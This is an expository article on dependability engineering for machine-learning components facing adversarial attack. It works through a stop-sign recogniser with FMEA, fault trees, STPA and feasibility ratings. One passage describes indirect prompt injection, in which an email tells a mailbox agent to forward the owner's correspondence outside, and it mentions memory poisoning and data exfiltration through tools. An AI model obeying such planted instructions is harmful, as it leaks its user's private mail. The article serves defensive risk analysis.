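# Fault Forecasting and Fault Tolerance for Machine-Learning Components under Adversarial Attack

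## Faults, failures and the two ways of living with them

Fault forecasting and fault tolerance are two methods of dependability engineering, the discipline that studies how far people can justifiably trust a computing system. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults a system contains, how often they will become active and what harm they are likely to do. Fault tolerance adds mechanisms that keep the system from failing while faults are still present. Engineers developed both methods for hardware that wears out and programs with ordinary bugs, and now apply them to machine-learning components, whose behaviour comes much more from training data than from instructions a programmer wrote.

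A machine-learning component makes some mistakes by accident, but an attacker who can alter its inputs can often find one that produces a wrong answer. Such attacks can undermine both fault forecasting and fault tolerance. A forecast depends on assumptions about which inputs will arrive, and an attacker can choose inputs that violate them. A tolerance mechanism depends on assumptions about which faults will occur, and an attacker who knows the mechanism can look for a fault outside those assumptions. How much protection can an engineer get from each method, and from the two together, when someone is trying to make the component fail?

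### A car that reads stop signs

A car has a camera behind the windscreen that sends a stream of images to a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted to fit labelled examples. For each image, the network lists the traffic signs in view, with each sign's position, a label such as "stop" or "speed limit 50", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the list includes "stop" with a high enough score, the car's driving software brakes to a halt at the line. If the label is "speed limit 50", the software adjusts the speed. In this first version of the example, the car has no map of known stop signs, no second network and no driver ready to brake, so nothing checks the label before the car acts on it.

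Attacks on machine-learning components are well documented. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists stop signs misread as speed limit signs among the well-known cases. It also describes a research demonstration in which black and white stickers on a road sign defeated a classifier. The attacks it reports from ordinary life are cruder and often aim at money. For example, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020, some by people wearing masks or holding up pictures or videos of others.

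### From fault to failure

Many later papers on machine learning use the vocabulary of *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). It defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, and it can be internal or external to the system. A vulnerability is an internal fault that lets an external fault do harm.

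In the car, the chain begins with an internal fault. Training has left the network with weights that respond too strongly to certain patterns of black and white patches. This flaw is dormant for months, while the car stops at every sign. Then someone puts patches of the right shape on a stop sign. The doctored sign is an external, malicious fault, and the flaw is a vulnerability because it lets the sign do harm. The network returns "speed limit 50", which is an error in the state of the car. The failure occurs when the driving software acts on this label and the car crosses the junction without stopping.

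The error occurs only when the network has the flaw and the sign has the stickers. An error does not always become a failure. The car may already be braking for a lorry, or the network may return "stop" for the next twenty images, taken from closer up, early enough for the car to brake. Avižienis and colleagues attribute such cases to redundancy, intentional or not, and to errors that disappear before anything depends on them. Designers use fault tolerance to try to keep errors from becoming failures.

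Whether the wrong label counts as a failure also depends on where one draws the system boundary. If the system is the network alone, the label is already a failure, because the network has delivered a wrong result to the software that depends on it. A component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it, so the chain starts again one level up. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language-model agents, which can call outside tools to carry out a task. When a tool server returns a malformed result or none at all, the server has failed, and the agent faces an external fault. The paper's experiments deliberately exclude attackers.

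Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. In an ordinary program, an engineer can often find the faulty line, such as one that uses a buffer without checking its length, but a trained network seldom has such a line. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied cameras that locate the runway for a landing aircraft. They note that engineers can rarely tell why a network fails on an input that resembles its training data, and they give adversarial attacks as one known source of such failures. Engineers therefore have to infer a flaw in the weights from the network's wrong answers, and they can't repair it as they would a missing check.

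Deciding what counts as a failure also takes some judgement, because the written specification may describe the system's purpose badly. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) give the example of a pedestrian detector in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. It is similarly unclear whether anything has failed when a network labels a photograph of a stop sign on a bus shelter "stop" and the car brakes.

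Standards also define these terms differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, which defines a fault as the manifestation of an error in software. Under this definition the error, which may be a human mistake, comes before the fault, the reverse of the order above.

### Adversarial inputs, in pictures and in text

An adversarial input is an input that an attacker has chosen to make the component give a wrong or harmful output. With images, researchers usually start from an ordinary picture and look for the smallest change that does the job. Write *x* for the pixel values, *f(x)* for the label that the component returns and *l* for some other label that the attacker wants. Delseny and colleagues repeat the definition that Szegedy and colleagues gave in 2014: find the change *r* of smallest size ‖*r*‖ such that

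*f(x + r) = l*

The corresponding desirable property is local robustness. A component *f* is locally robust at *x*, up to size ε, if *f(x + r) = f(x)* for every perturbation *r* smaller than ε.

Whether a change to an image counts as small depends on how one measures it. Faint noise changes every pixel slightly, and a person may not see it. A sticker changes a small share of the pixels a great deal, so it is small when measured by the number of pixels changed but large when measured by the biggest change to any single pixel. A network that withstands faint noise may still fail on stickers.

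The notion of a small change is much harder to apply to text. Suppose a language-model agent with access to a mailbox is asked by its owner to summarise the new messages, and one message tells the agent to forward the owner's correspondence to an outside address. The attacker did not have to compute a perturbation, and the hostile sentence may be in plain English. Vassilev and colleagues call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection and attribute it to such models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. The message is the external fault, and the lack of a firm boundary between instructions and data is the vulnerability. If the agent then prepares to forward the mail, that plan is the error, and the failure occurs when the agent sends the mail.

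*Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) notes that systems with numerical inputs also face adversarial inputs, but that the ambiguity between instruction and data adds a separate risk, which can enter through a filename or a line in a log. The same agent will also go wrong without an attacker. For this reason, *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) lists nonmalicious faults, such as wrong units and duplicate jobs, separately from adversarial ones, such as unauthorised actions induced through prompts or outside content. It also states what its attacker cannot do, such as alter protected clocks. A threat model is a statement of this kind, covering what attackers know, what they may change and what resources they have.

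In *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018) introduced the idea of treating adversarial inputs as faults in the engineer's sense. Avižienis and colleagues had already defined an attack as a malicious external fault, but research on the fault tolerance of neural networks had mostly concerned internal faults, such as neurons that stop working. Galloway and colleagues proposed counting the input as a source of external faults and examining how gradually a network's performance declines as those faults grow stronger.

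They trained two small networks to read house numbers in street photographs, one of them with weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. They then disturbed 1,000 test images with increasing force. Besides accuracy they measured how much the network's answer *T* reveals about the true label *Y*:

*I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T)*

*H(Y)* is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the network's answer, about 3.2 bits for these images, and *H(Y|T)* is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. On clean images the network without weight decay did better, with 94% accuracy and 2.75 bits against 90% and 2.50 bits for the other. Under an attack that pushed each digit towards one particular wrong digit, the network without weight decay lost about 0.75 bits at the worst point and the other lost about 0.50. The network that scored better on clean images therefore held up worse under attack,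 although two four-layer networks tested on one set of images provide little evidence about a modern car's vision system. Both networks tolerated random noise better than any other disturbance in the comparison.

As the attack grew stronger still, accuracy dropped to zero while the information climbed to its maximum. By then the attack had turned every 5 into a picture of a 6, and the network correctly classified it as a 6. Similarly, if a vandal replaced a stop sign with a genuine speed limit sign, the network would classify the new sign correctly but the car would still fail to stop, and no improvement to the network would prevent that.

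Faults inside the component differ from hostile inputs. For example, a bit may flip in the memory that holds the weights, or a node of the network may go dead and output zero. In *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings*, Duddu, Pillai and colleagues (2019) concluded that training a network against adversarial inputs makes it less tolerant of such internal faults. They measured fault tolerance indirectly, using the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on test data as a proxy. Their result is a reason to test for both adversarial robustness and fault tolerance rather than infer one from the other. Attackers can also cause internal faults deliberately. Avižienis and colleagues mention an attacker who heats a computer's memory with a hairdryer to cause errors that open a way past its security.

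### Four means, grouped two ways

Avižienis and colleagues divide the means of dealing with faults into four kinds. Fault prevention stops faults from arising or getting into the system. Fault removal reduces the number and severity of those that get in anyway. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults are present, their future incidence and their likely consequences. Fault tolerance keeps the system from failing when faults are present.

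Avižienis and colleagues then group the four in two ways. The first pairs prevention with tolerance, which provide a service that people can trust, and removal with forecasting, which give people grounds for confidence in that service. The second pairs prevention with removal, which aim at a system free of faults, and tolerance with forecasting, which are about living with a system that has faults. They call these two pairs fault avoidance and fault acceptance.

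| | Provides trustworthy service | Gives confidence in the service |
|---|---|---|
| Fault avoidance | Prevention: collect training pictures of signs in every weather | Removal: test the network, find the signs it misreads, retrain it |
| Fault acceptance | Tolerance: check the label against a map before the car acts on it | Forecasting: estimate how many stop signs in 100,000 the network will miss |

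The case for fault acceptance is that avoidance never removes every fault, because imperfect development methods introduce faults and imperfect testing misses some of them. In machine learning, the remaining faults are hard to reduce. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the widely used learning algorithms lack security proofs like those that support modern cryptography, and that adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, usually reduces accuracy on clean inputs. For language models, they describe an approach in which designers assume that the model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it, and limit the damage elsewhere in the system.

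The two halves of fault acceptance, forecasting and tolerance, depend on each other. Suppose the car's requirement allows one missed stop sign in 100,000 and the forecast for the network alone is one in 1,000. Forecasting identifies this gap but doesn't close it. A tolerance mechanism, such as a check against a map, might close it, but the map has faults of its own and the check will sometimes fail. The engineer therefore also has to forecast how the mechanism will behave, including its coverage, which is the probability that it works when a fault of the stated class occurs.

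### Where tolerance begins

A network that gives the right label despite a sticker and a car that stops despite a wrong label both loosely tolerate a fault. Delseny and colleagues separate the two with a picture of four zones, and use "robustness" only for what the component can withstand by itself. In the first zone, normal operation, the component works under the conditions its designers planned for, such as a clean sign in daylight. The second zone, robustness, extends this to conditions such as a faded sign or a sticker too small to change the label. In the third zone, the component fails, but mechanisms elsewhere in the system keep the whole system from failing. In the fourth, conditions exceed what those mechanisms can handle, and the system fails too.

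The car's fault tolerance begins in the third zone, where the label is already wrong. Delseny and colleagues single out two kinds of fault that can put a component there during operation: conditions that differ from those in training, and adversarial inputs. Fog thickens gradually, so the car may pass through one zone after another and get some warning. But an adversarial input can put the car in the third zone from the first image, even if a person sees a clean sign in daylight.

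If the car also has a map of every permanent stop sign, the driving software can stop the car wherever the map shows one. The stickered sign at the old junction still gets the label "speed limit 50", but the car stops anyway. A stop sign put up for roadworks last week is not on the map, so the car drives straight through if that sign has stickers on it. An attacker who knows about the map therefore has good reason to target that sign.

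## Listing how the component can fail and setting requirements from the list

Engineers can look for gaps like the unmapped roadworks sign before the car is on the road by listing how the component can fail and tracing each failure to the harm it could do. Avižienis and colleagues call this qualitative evaluation, one of the two halves of fault forecasting. It identifies, classifies and ranks failure modes, the distinct ways in which a component can fail, along with the combinations of events that would make the whole system fail. The other half assigns probabilities to them. The list has to come first because engineers can't estimate the probability of a failure they haven't thought of.

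### From the system boundary to a requirement

The engineer draws the system boundary, lists the failure modes, traces the causes and effects of each, ranks the modes, and writes requirements for those that matter most.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, analysed a camera module much like the one in the stop-sign car. They drew the boundary around the network, which takes in camera images and sends a list of objects to the planning software. At this boundary, a stop-sign recogniser can fail in only a few ways. It can miss a sign, report one that isn't there, give a sign the wrong label, put it in the wrong place or answer too late. These failures have many more possible causes, and their effects depend on how the rest of the car uses the output. For example, the car may drive across a junction without stopping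 after a missed sign, or brake on an open road with traffic behind it after a false one.

Car makers turn the list into requirements by following ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the sequence. Engineers identify hazards, set a top-level safety goal for each, and refine the goal into functional, technical and finally hardware and software requirements. Suppose the goal is that the car stops at every stop sign on its route. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² from 50 km/h needs about 24 metres to stop, and it travels another 7 metres if the software takes half a second to react. The network might then be required to report each sign at least 35 metres before the line.

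### FMEA, fault trees and STPA

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the component. A team of experts goes through the component's functions and gives each failure mode a row in a table, with its causes, effects and countermeasures. Many teams also score the rows. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) uses scales from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often the failure arises) and detectability (where a high score means the failure is likely to go unnoticed). Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number. *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems* (2025) criticises FMEA because its chains of cause and effect are too short, which matters when a failure occurs only if several things go wrong at once.

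A fault tree starts from the harm and works down to its causes. The top event in the car's tree is "car crosses the junction without stopping". Once the car has a map, this event requires both that the network reports no stop sign and that the map shows none, so an AND gate joins these two branches. Under the network's branch, an OR gate joins glare, fog, a sticker and a corrupted weight, any of which is enough by itself to make the network miss the sign. The tree shows which combinations cause the harm, such as a sticker on a sign that is missing from the map.

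System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines the commands that pass through a system. *RL-STPA* (2026) gives the steps in order. The analyst names the losses to prevent, draws a diagram of what controls what, looks for control actions that could be unsafe, works out why each might occur, and derives safety requirements. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) checks whether each control action could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. The car's command to brake is absent if the car misses the sign, and stopped early if the car sees the sign, loses it behind a van and speeds up again.

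*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that STPA can also find accidents in which nothing is broken. For example, a car might be following a lorry that has a stop sign strapped to its back. The network recognises the sign correctly, the driving software obeys it, and the car brakes in fast motorway traffic. An FMEA of the network could easily miss this accident, because the network has not failed.

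The method also suits the language-model agent with mailbox access, since *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) counts such agents as possible controllers, along with people and ordinary programs. The agent's control action is "send message", which is unsafe whenever the owner has not asked for it. However, the method takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios to examine.

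### One failure with two causes

The table below works through one FMEA entry for the stop-sign recogniser twice, with scores made up for illustration.

| | Accidental cause | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Network reports no stop sign | Network reports no stop sign |
| Cause | Low sun shines into the lens | Someone puts a patterned sticker on the sign |
| Effect | Car crosses the junction without stopping | Car crosses the junction without stopping |
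| Severity | 9 | 9 |
| Occurrence | 4, from test drives | No basis for a score |
| Detectability | 4, because a washed-out image is easy to recognise | 8, because the image looks normal |
| Risk priority number | 144 | 72 if occurrence is 1, 720 if it is 10 |

The sticker gets the same severity score as glare, because the crossing traffic is just as dangerous whatever made the network miss the sign. But if the team arrived at 9 by averaging over quiet and busy junctions, it needs to raise the score for the sticker, because an attacker can pick the busiest junction.

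Past driving is a poorer guide to the occurrence score for an attack than for a natural hazard. The sun's position doesn't depend on whether the car can cope with glare, so last winter's test drives are a fair guide to next winter's glare. But a million test drives without a hostile sticker may show only that few such cars were on the road and nobody had yet had a reason to make one. No record of past driving could settle whether the sticker's occurrence score should be 1 or 2. If the team takes the clean record at face value and enters a 1, the sticker scores 72, and the team would set it aside by the standard of Nair and colleagues, who treated 125 as the mark of a high risk. If the team enters a 2, the sticker ties with glare at 144.

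### Effort in place of frequency

Under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, analysts rate how feasible an attack is instead of how often it has happened. According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), analysts describe a threat scenario, trace the attack paths that would lead to it, and rate each path on four levels from very low to high. Feasibility and impact together determine a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard lets analysts choose how to rate feasibility, but one of its example methods adds up scores for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) describes the total as a measure of the effort an attack requires.

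Suppose a team gives an attack higher scores the more effort it takes, and rates feasibility as medium for a total of 14 to 19 and high for anything lower. An attacker who designs a sticker from scratch needs some weeks (4), an expert's skill (6) and confidential knowledge of the network (7), but can reach the sign on most nights (1) and needs only a printer (0). The total is 18, so feasibility is medium. If someone then posts a working pattern online, the scores for time, expertise and knowledge fall to 0, the total falls to 1, and feasibility becomes high. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes a scheme in which serious impact gives a risk value of 3 at low feasibility and 5 at high, so the sticker's risk value rises from 4 to 5 even though nobody has attacked a car.

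When several attack paths lead to the same threat, the standard's example is to give the threat the rating of the most feasible path. This makes sense if the attacker can choose any path, but it can hide the effect of a defence. For example, someone with a spanner can take down a stop sign, so the threat "car does not stop" rates high whatever the engineers do to the network. Only the separate rating for the sticker path would show whether better training had made that attack harder.

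The five factors cover the attacker's access and effort but leave out the attacker's gain, which affects how many people will try an attack. Impact doesn't cover gain either, because it measures what the victim loses. Putting stickers on a stop sign earns an attacker little or no money, but the mailbox owner's correspondence may be worth a good deal to a fraudster. An analyst therefore has to add a note on motive to each row.

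Feasibility ratings are still opinions. Pavlitska and colleagues gave a medium rating to a sticker that makes the network see an empty road where there is a vehicle, because the attacker has to get physically close, and a high rating to planting manipulated images in the training data. They say the ratings rest on their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts. Such a rating at least comes with a reason that a colleague can dispute, unlike an occurrence score of 1 based on an empty incident log.

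### Catalogues of attacks

Car engineers may not know what attackers can do to a neural network, so it helps to start from a catalogue of attacks. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attacks by the kind of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The engineers can use each heading as a prompt. Going through the life cycle, for instance, prompts them to consider the people who collect and label the training pictures as well as stickers on the road.

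ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, is a more detailed list of attack techniques against AI systems, with countermeasures and case studies. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 release contained 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. The release also introduced a grade for the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. Turning these grades into occurrence scores would be a mistake, because a technique can stay at "feasible" for years while the systems it works on are rare, then spread quickly when they become common.

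The catalogue adds rows that the mailbox agent's designers might have missed. Two of the techniques new in that release are planting false content in an agent's stored memory and smuggling data out through the tools the agent calls. MITRE (2026) used ATLAS in this way to map the risks of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that clears its user's inbox and sends emails. But a list built from a catalogue goes out of date. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with industry helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that ATLAS now has a new release every month.

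### What an analysis of a working tool found

Nair and colleagues studied the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web-based tool from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas that outlines structures on a patient's CT scan and plans radiation treatment. Experts had already done two failure mode and effects analyses (FMEAs) of the tool. The first covered one type of plan for cervical cancer and listed 68 failure modes. The second covered contouring and planning more broadly and listed 290, of which 126 were unique to automation.

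For the third round, the developers, physicists and quality engineers asked four language models for failures that the experts had overlooked. The team discarded 44 of the 190 candidates as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 new ones. They then scored these without consulting the models' own scores. Only 3 scored above 125, and all 3 concerned people. The highest-scoring failure, at 8 × 5 × 9 = 360, was a user skipping the manual quality check, believing that the software had already done it.

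The models gave the 79 failures an average risk priority number of 110, while the experts gave them an average of 36. The agreement index between the two rankings was 0.53, where chance would produce 0.5. The experts' ranking deserves more trust because only the experts knew the tool, but a gap this wide shows how much a risk priority number depends on who does the scoring.

The analysis sorted the new failures under eight causes, including software errors, operator errors and data transfer, but none of the eight is an attacker. The closest entry is a user account with the wrong permissions, which the team classed as off-label use and scored at 90. The tool accepts scans and returns treatment files over the web, so someone who altered either in transit could do serious harm. People who knew the tool well produced hundreds of entries over three rounds, but the third round asked for more entries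 like those already listed, so it was unlikely to find a kind of cause that nobody was looking for.

Some failures also appear only in use. *Validation is not enough* followed clinical prediction systems after deployment and found three recurring failure modes that earlier evidence would have captured only partly. In one, a model still ranks patients correctly, but its stated probabilities drift away from the true rates. Engineers therefore need to keep adding to the list after the component goes into service.

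### Budgets, sensors and faults to be tolerated

An engineer can use the list to divide the system's requirement among its parts. The network misses one sign in 1,000 and the car's limit is one in 100,000, so the map has to supply at least 99 of every 100 signs that the network misses. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes choosing an accuracy target as a trade-off among the cost of collecting data, the error rate that remains, and the cost of dealing with errors elsewhere in the design. The figure of 99 in 100 holds for glare, which is no more likely to affect unmapped signs than mapped ones, but it does not hold for an attacker, who would pick signs that are missing from the map.

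The rows also help in choosing sensors. A camera that handles strong contrast better would solve much of the glare problem but would not help with the sticker. A laser scanner that measures the sign's eight-sided outline might help with both, as long as the sticker does not change the outline.

In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) used a list of defect classes to choose test pictures for a stop-sign recogniser. They checked which combinations of weather, lighting and sign size were missing from the existing pictures and whether the network could withstand added noise, then added pictures to fill the gaps. The new pictures were meant to expose weaknesses, and the network performed worse on the enlarged test set. They also proposed a monitor that restricts the network's output at run time when an input is unlike any in the tests.

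The list can also be used to set requirements without probabilities. Avižienis and colleagues observe that specifications for some fault-tolerant systems state which types of fault the system must tolerate, and how many of them, in addition to any numerical target. Aerospace specifications have long used strings such as "FO/FS" (fail-operational, fail-safe), which means that the system must keep working after the first failure and may stop working after the second, provided it stops safely. They think such lists would be unnecessary if engineers could assess every kind of fault numerically, and they name security against intentional faults as a case where probability theory gives no accepted basis for doing so. For the car, the list might read as follows.

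- Glare blinds the camera for up to two seconds: the car still stops at the line.
- One of two cameras fails: the car drives on. Both fail: it pulls over.
- Stickers cover up to a tenth of a stop sign, and the person who designed them has a copy of the network: the car still stops at the line.

The last entry differs from the aerospace pattern of counting broken units. If both cameras look at the same stickered sign, it is unclear whether the car has suffered one fault or two. An entry for an attack has to describe what the attacker knows and what the attacker can change, because a count of faults does not limit what an attacker can do.

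### Missing classes and missing threat models

A list can omit whole classes of fault because of its scope. Delseny and colleagues, for example, state at the start of their white paper that they do not address cybersecurity. That limit is legitimate, but an engineer who used the paper as a checklist would omit cybersecurity too. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, reviewed 160 papers and code repositories and sorted the faults of AI services into five classes: data, development, deployment, network transmission and external attack. The car's list so far contains no deployment faults, such as a workshop installing last year's weights.

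The National Academies recommend that several teams write requirements independently, and regard agreement between them as an important sign that the requirements are valid. This would catch an oversight by one team, but not an assumption that all the teams share. For example, teams of safety engineers may well all assume that someone else is responsible for dealing with attackers.

A list that includes attacks can still be of little use if it states no threat model. Pavlitska and colleagues give the perception module the security goal of avoiding errors caused by adversarial manipulation of the input. This is fine as a heading, but nobody could test a network against it, because it sets no limit on the size of the sticker, the attacker's knowledge of the network or the time available. An attacker without limits can cover the whole sign. The car's entry about stickers on a tenth of the sign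 is narrower and probably doesn't cover some stronger attackers, but a test team could show that the car fails it.

### What counts as a sign

Even a requirement with a clear threat model contains words such as "stop sign" and "pedestrian" that a programmer cannot translate into conditions on pixels. The dictionary definition of a pedestrian leaves out wheelchair users, so Delseny and colleagues tried writing "person" instead. But the dictionary defines "person" as "human", which is no easier to find in an image, and the search for more basic terms never ends.

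ISO 26262 recommends methods for checking software at each stage. Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of these methods an engineer could still apply to a component without a specification, giving more weight to the more strongly recommended ones. About half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods could not be applied, even assuming that people could understand the component's inner workings. People generally cannot understand the inner workings of a neural network, and that obstacle alone rules out about three quarters of the verification methods.

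One response is to treat the training data as a specification. Delseny and colleagues hold that the dataset is part of the specification and should meet the same standards of correctness and completeness, and the National Academies say that each learning component has a set of training examples in place of a written specification. Salay and Czarnecki disagree. A specification is valuable because it covers every possible input, perhaps infinitely many, but a training set covers only its own examples, which may not represent the rest. Training a network to fit those examples also doesn't check the network independently.

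Their objection is especially strong for attacks, because an attacker looks for inputs that the examples do not cover. As a remedy, they propose only partial specifications, which are rules that hold for all inputs without fully describing any of them. Local robustness is one such rule, since engineers can require it without first defining a stop sign. The National Academies add that methods for proving that a network follows such rules cover only restricted kinds of change and do not scale to large networks.

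A stop sign is easier to specify than a pedestrian because traffic regulations define its shape, colour and lettering. But the regulations don't define how much of the sign snow, rust or stickers can cover before a driver is no longer expected to recognise it. Sahu and Carlan left the age and condition of signs out of their operating conditions because their pictures did not record them. The car's requirement sets the limit for stickers at a tenth of the sign, a figure someone had to choose. If stickers covered a fifth of the sign, most drivers would still stop, but the requirement would not oblige the car to do so.

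## Estimating how often the component will fail

The stop-sign car is allowed to miss at most one sign in 100,000. To check whether it meets that requirement, engineers use the numerical half of fault forecasting, which assigns probabilities to the listed failure modes. They can count failures that happen every week, but safety requirements mostly concern rarer failures, so engineers have to estimate their probability from tests that produced few or no failures.

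### Testing on an operational profile

An operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs a component receives in ordinary use. For the stop-sign recogniser, it gives the share of signs the car will encounter in daylight, at night, in fog and so on. Engineers draw test cases at random from the profile, so that each condition makes up about the same share of the test as of real driving. The following calculation uses made-up figures for illustration.

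| Condition | Share of signs met | Signs missed | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 2 in 10,000 | 0.00018 |
| Night | 8% | 4 in 1,000 | 0.00032 |
| Fog or snow | 2% | 25 in 1,000 | 0.00050 |
| All conditions | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00100 |

Half the missed signs come from the 2% of encounters in fog or snow. If the maker sells the same car in a country where fog or snow accounts for 10% of encounters and clear daylight for 82%, the unchanged network will miss about 3 signs in 1,000. A failure probability therefore means little without the profile used to calculate it.

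According to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), such a test needs equipment that reproduces the real environment, an accurate profile, random sampling, and an oracle that correctly decides whether each output was right. Using the system haphazardly doesn't count as random sampling. Test drivers who always start from the same depot and stay at home when it snows will see too many of the same signs and too few snow-covered ones. The estimate also assumes that the future will resemble the past, so the engineers have to rule out effects that grow with time. Bloomfield and Rushby include exposure to security threats among these effects.

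The trials have to be independent too. A camera that takes 30 images a second records 300 images of one sign during a ten-second approach. If a branch hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in most of the others, so the 300 images amount to one trial.

### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose the component gets through *n* independent trials without failing, and call its unknown probability of failure per trial *p*. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find how large *p* could be before a clean run became surprising, set that probability to 5%:

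(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The engineer can then state with 95% confidence that *p* is below 3/*n*. This means that if *p* were 3/*n* or more, *n* clean trials in a row would happen at most one time in 20. To claim a failure rate below one in a million, the engineer therefore needs three million clean trials.

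Showing that the car meets its limit of one miss in 100,000 takes 300,000 stop signs without a miss. If a car meets four signs an hour, a hundred test cars would each have to drive 750 hours, which a large maker could afford. The network by itself would fail the test, since at one miss in 1,000 it would miss about 300 of those signs, but the network and the map together might pass. If they missed one sign, the bound would rise to about 4.7/*n* and the test would need about 470,000 signs. If the engineers retrained the network to correct that miss, they would have to start counting again, because the earlier results would be for a different network.

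For stricter requirements, the amount of testing needed becomes impractical. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of airliners, where a catastrophic failure may occur no more than about once in a billion hours. After *n* hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another *n* hours without one is only about even. So even an even chance of a billion hours of safe flight would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 115,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than a century.

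Aircraft still get certified because engineers also examine the design and construction until they are confident that few or no faults remain. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if this confidence reaches 95%, *n* hours without failure justify expecting about 10*n* more. A maker who needs assurance for the first 100,000 hours of service can get it from 10,000 hours of testing, and can then use the first year's experience as evidence for the second. But Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible to understand a machine-learning component well enough to reach this confidence, because its internal workings are opaque. The maker of the stop-sign network knows that it has faults but not where they are, and so can't extrapolate tenfold from its tests.

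### From errors per input to failures per hour

Machine-learning engineers usually report errors per input, while safety engineers work with failures per hour. Converting between the two requires knowing how many inputs the component handles in an hour. Delseny and colleagues give the example of an obstacle detector with an error rate of 0.001. In a city, where the car meets about one obstacle a minute, the detector fails 60 × 0.001 = 0.06 times an hour, or about once every 17 hours. In the countryside, with one obstacle an hour, it fails 0.001 times an hour, so it looks sixty times safer even though its error rate per obstacle is the same.

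The same conversion helps show where a limit such as one missed sign in 100,000 might come from. At four signs an hour and one miss in 1,000, the network misses 0.004 signs an hour, so 10,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day miss 40 signs a day. If one in every 1,000 of these misses led to a fatal crash, the cars would have 4 fatal crashes per million hours from stop signs alone. Bloomfield and Rushby put the rate for American road traffic at a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, which at 30 miles an hour is about 0.3 per million hours. With the limit of one miss in 100,000, the rate from stop signs would fall to 0.04 per million hours. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that even a tenfold improvement on human drivers would not satisfy the public, and they consider a target 100 or even 1,000 times better plausible.

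### Guarantees from the training data

It would save a great deal of testing if engineers could infer the error rate on the road from the error rate on the training examples. Statistical learning theory offers generalisation bounds for this purpose. The classical one, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis established, states that with probability at least 1 − ε the error in operation exceeds the error in training by no more than δ. Delseny and colleagues give an upper limit for δ:

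δ ≤ *C*₁ √(*VC*/*N*) + *C*₂ √(log(1/ε)/*N*)

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants. *VC* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of examples that this type of network could fit however they were labelled. It measures how easily the network could memorise its training set without learning anything about road signs.

Delseny and colleagues take a *VC* of 10⁵ for a deep network and ask for a δ of 10⁻⁵. Ignoring constants, the first term requires √(10⁵/*N*) = 10⁻⁵, so *N* must be about 10¹⁵. At one labelled picture a second, a dataset of that size would take about 30 million years to collect. They conclude that the approach is correct in theory but intractable in practice. Researchers have since proved tighter bounds for some cases.

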